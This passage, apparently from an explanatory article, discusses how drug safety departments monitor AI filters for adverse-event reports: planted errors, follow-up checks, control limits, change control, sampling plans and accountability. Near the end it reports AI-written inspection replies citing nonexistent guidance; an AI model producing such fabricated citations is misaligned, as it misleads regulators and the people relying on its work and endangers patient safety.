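They have therefore probably missed about two. The estimate is rough, because 80% measured on 50 errors has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the best errors to plant are the system's own past errors, especially ones that a reviewer initially missed.

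Planting errors makes errors more common. In laboratory searches, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. Reviewers may therefore be less vigilant in weeks without planted errors than the test suggests. The department also has to keep the altered reports out of the real safety database, where they could distort the statistics or reach a regulator. A separate test queue prevents this, but reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

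### Checking against later information

Sometimes the correct answer arrives after the system has made its decision. *Anna*, a 2025 paper on software for veterinary records, describes a check that uses these later answers. At regular intervals, such as every six months, the operators retrieve the final diagnosis for every prediction, positive or negative. A language model compares each prediction with the diagnosis, an expert reviews any disagreements, and people check some of the model's comparisons.

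A drug safety department could do the same with follow-up letters. If the filter passed a report as non-serious and the doctor later mentions a hospital stay, someone should check whether the original report already mentioned it. If the patient went into hospital after that report was written, the filter was right at the time. The department could also compare duplicate reports. If the Porto hospital's report of the case is labelled serious and the family doctor's is not, one of the labels may be wrong.

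This check can miss many errors because companies seek less follow-up on reports they consider unimportant, so wrongly passed reports are the least likely to receive a correction. A department can reduce this bias by requesting follow-up on a random sample of passed reports.

### Monitoring the system after launch

Random samples may take months to reveal a gradual decline in performance, so departments also need figures they can check every week. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists many such figures, including changes in the input, the distribution of outputs, missed cases, results for subgroups, and how often doctors override the system.

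Some of these figures don't require anyone to know the correct answers. Suppose the filter normally labels 30% of 1,000 weekly reports serious. Chance variation should keep the share within these limits in about 95% of weeks:

*p* ± 2 × √[*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*] = 30% ± 2.9 percentage points

If the share falls to 25%, people should immediately read an extra sample. The cause may be harmless, such as a burst of mild reports about a new vaccine. With these limits, chance alone will also trigger two or three alarms a year.

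*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (2025) reports results from a radiotherapy department that used limits of this kind. Its software outlines regions on medical scans, and the monitoring system measured how much staff adjusted each outline. It reported 3.0% of the outlines as outliers, compared with the 4.6% expected from normally distributed data.

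Staff adjusted the outlines less during routine monitoring than in the tests before launch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers thought staff had probably taken extra care in the earlier tests, though they also considered automation bias as an explanation. Corrections can fall because the software has improved or because reviewers have become less careful. Planted errors can help show which has happened. If reviewers still catch as many of them as before, better software is the more likely explanation.

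Departments also need to test the system whenever the model changes. But users of a public model may not know exactly when its developer retrains it, as Niklas Norén notes in Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*. He suggests freezing the version for critical systems. Even then, performance can still fall if the incoming reports change.

A fixed set of test cases with known answers, rerun after every change, helps to locate the cause when combined with fresh random samples:

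| Fixed test cases | Fresh samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The model or its instructions changed |
| Same | Worse | The incoming reports changed |
| Worse | Same | The change affects cases that are rare at the moment |

CIOMS wants any change to an AI system to go through the same controls as the original launch, followed by a period of closer monitoring. Reviewers should prioritise reports that the change could affect. If developers alter how the system reads Portuguese, for example, a random sample from all languages might contain few Portuguese reports. In a change control plan, the department can set the conditions in advance, such as no new errors on the fixed cases and a full human check of the first 500 Portuguese reports.

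Even a large system can go into operation before such a plan is ready. CIOMS describes a regulator whose duplicate finder had screened more than 30 million old reports by July 2025 and was processing about 8,000 new ones a day. Nobody can check all of its output, and CIOMS notes that a "solid QA plan is not yet in place". The regulator plans periodic audits, and reviewers can inspect the groups of duplicates, but only in the case series they are examining. A random sample of all the reports marked as duplicates would give a better estimate of how many genuine cases the software wrongly removes from the statistics.

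### When can people check less, and when should they check more?

CIOMS allows departments to check less often, check fewer reports or check each one less thoroughly as good results accumulate. Companies have been cautious so far. Human translators still check every output of the translation assistant described earlier, even though they rarely correct it. The team behind it is considering checking only a sample of outputs, with a different sample size for each language.

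A low correction rate is not enough to justify such a switch, because it counts only the errors that translators noticed. The team could first have other translators translate the original text without seeing the AI's version, then compare the two translations for lost negations, wrong dates and other important differences. It should also reduce checks in stages, because a department that goes from checking every report to checking 30 a week loses most of its ability to notice a decline.

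The department should decide in advance what will bring the checks back. It might use rules like these:

| Event | Human response |
|---|---|
| The seriousness filter misses too many cases | Read every report labelled non-serious |
| The model, its instructions or its dictionary changes | Check all affected output for a fixed period |
| Reports arrive about a new type of product | Check all of them until there are enough for a reliable test |
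| A weekly figure crosses its limit | Read an extra random sample within days |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Find out why, and repeat recent samples |

CIOMS recommends a full review after a seriousness filter fails. The department should also reread older reports, because the failure may have begun at any time since the last good result. If the filter passes 2,000 reports a week and people sample them only once a quarter, the department could have to reread 26,000 reports. That would take 2,600 hours at six minutes each, and some of the deadlines will already have passed. More frequent checks reduce the number of reports to reread.

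The full review should end only when fresh samples show that the fix worked. Novo Nordisk replaced its call-centre contractor in October 2023 and completed corrective measures, including new training material. But it kept invalidating reports that had usable patient identifiers. It also closed another internal investigation without confirming that it had sent all the overdue reports to the FDA.

### Is it safer to read everything?

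Many people in regulated industries would prefer that a human check every case. *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a human in the loop as still the norm for many functions that directly affect product quality or patient safety. Sampling also leaves wrongly passed reports outside the sample uncorrected.

How much time AI saves when people check all its output depends on the task. It can still save substantial time when it drafts work that a person would otherwise do from scratch. In the trial of GPT-4 for report intake, the estimated saving was 20 minutes per case after accounting for the time people spent reviewing the output. The translation assistant reduced translation work by about 30%, even with a person checking every text. A filter, however, saves time only if some reports go unread.

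The table compares several plans for the filter that passes 100,000 reports a year, 200 of them wrongly. It assumes that each reading takes six minutes and that reviewers recognise 80% of errors, except in the last row.

| Plan | Hours per year | Serious reports found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,870 each quarter | 750 | 12 |
| All 5,000 high-risk reports | 500 | 80 |
| All high-risk reports, plus 1,870 others each quarter | 1,250 | 86 |
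| All reports | 10,000 | 160 |
| All reports, but reviewers recognise only half of the errors | 10,000 | 100 |

Reading everything finds the most errors, even with inattentive reviewers. But the combined plan finds 86 errors with an eighth of the work, and its random sample can reveal new problems. The plan's advantage depends on the department knowing where errors are concentrated. If the high-risk group contained only 20 of the 200 errors, it would find about 27.

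A full check is therefore better for a new system, for reports where a single miss could do great harm, and for departments with few reports. A company that passes only 5,000 reports a year would have to read about 1,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding one error at a rate of 0.2%. For the same assurance every quarter, it would have to read nearly all of them. The combined plan makes better use of time in a large department with good evidence about its errors. Even a department that reads everything should use blinded samples or planted errors to measure how much its reviewers miss.

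### Who answers for an error?

A drug company remains responsible for its reporting duties when it hires a contractor, as the FDA emphasised in its letter to Novo Nordisk. CIOMS applies the same principle to AI, which cannot be held accountable. With the translation assistant, the supplier runs the tool and checks every translation, but the drug company remains accountable and itself checks a sample of the finished intake work.

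Not knowing what the AI left out is a poor defence. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the drug maker that received the FDA's April 2026 warning letter about AI, had sold products without validating its manufacturing process. According to DLA Piper, the company told the agency it didn't know validation was required because its AI agent hadn't identified the requirement.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has had similar problems with companies' replies to its inspectors. Its *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) describes AI-written replies citing nonexistent guidance. Inaccuracies in one reply, about a serious failing that affected patient safety, raised the time needed to review it from about 4 hours to more than 20. The MHRA doesn't object to AI use, but it expects experienced people to review each reply and someone with authority to sign it off.

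CIOMS recommends that companies set up a governance group with members from different departments. The group names an accountable person for each stage of the system's life, including the approval before launch, and has measures ready to disable the system. A committee may meet too rarely to stop a failing filter in time, so one named person should be able to switch it off the same day. It makes little sense to blame a reviewer for approving an error if the department allowed ten seconds per report and did not provide the source document.

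Inspectors will want to see which version of the system processed a report, what it produced and who changed the result. CIOMS considers the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes a company's safety system, the right place to declare AI components in the EU. There is little public evidence on how such inspections go. MHRA inspectors had not yet inspected an AI system in pharmacovigilance when the agency's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024) appeared. European Drug Safety & AI's *AI in pharmacovigilance inspections* (2026), the programme for a February conference talk, refers to European inspections in 2025 that examined AI in the processing of safety reports, but detailed findings are hard to find.

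### Keeping enough people for the day the system fails

Every plan for restoring human checks depends on the department still having people who can do them, and automation may leave too few. Suppose a company processes 2,000 cases a day and AI saves 20 minutes on each. If the AI fails, the company needs about 670 extra hours of work a day, or more than 80 more full-time staff.

Few companies could keep that many people in reserve. Companies can instead prepare a simpler fallback, such as the previous version of the software or a set of rules that puts reports that may involve a death or hospital stay first. They can also train staff from other departments and rehearse a day without the system. Assessors who regularly judge reports without the AI's answer, as in blinded review, stay in practice for working without it.

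Reports can also get stuck during an outage without anyone making a wrong decision. Novo Nordisk learned on 9 December 2024 that a person taking semaglutide had reported suicidal thoughts. The case entered medical review a week later and stayed there until FDA inspectors identified it. The company sent it to the agency on 5 February, 58 days after receiving it, although the limit was 15 days. It has since introduced a daily review of the cases at each stage of the process. A daily list of unfinished cases, oldest first, would serve the same purpose whether a person or a program caused the delay.
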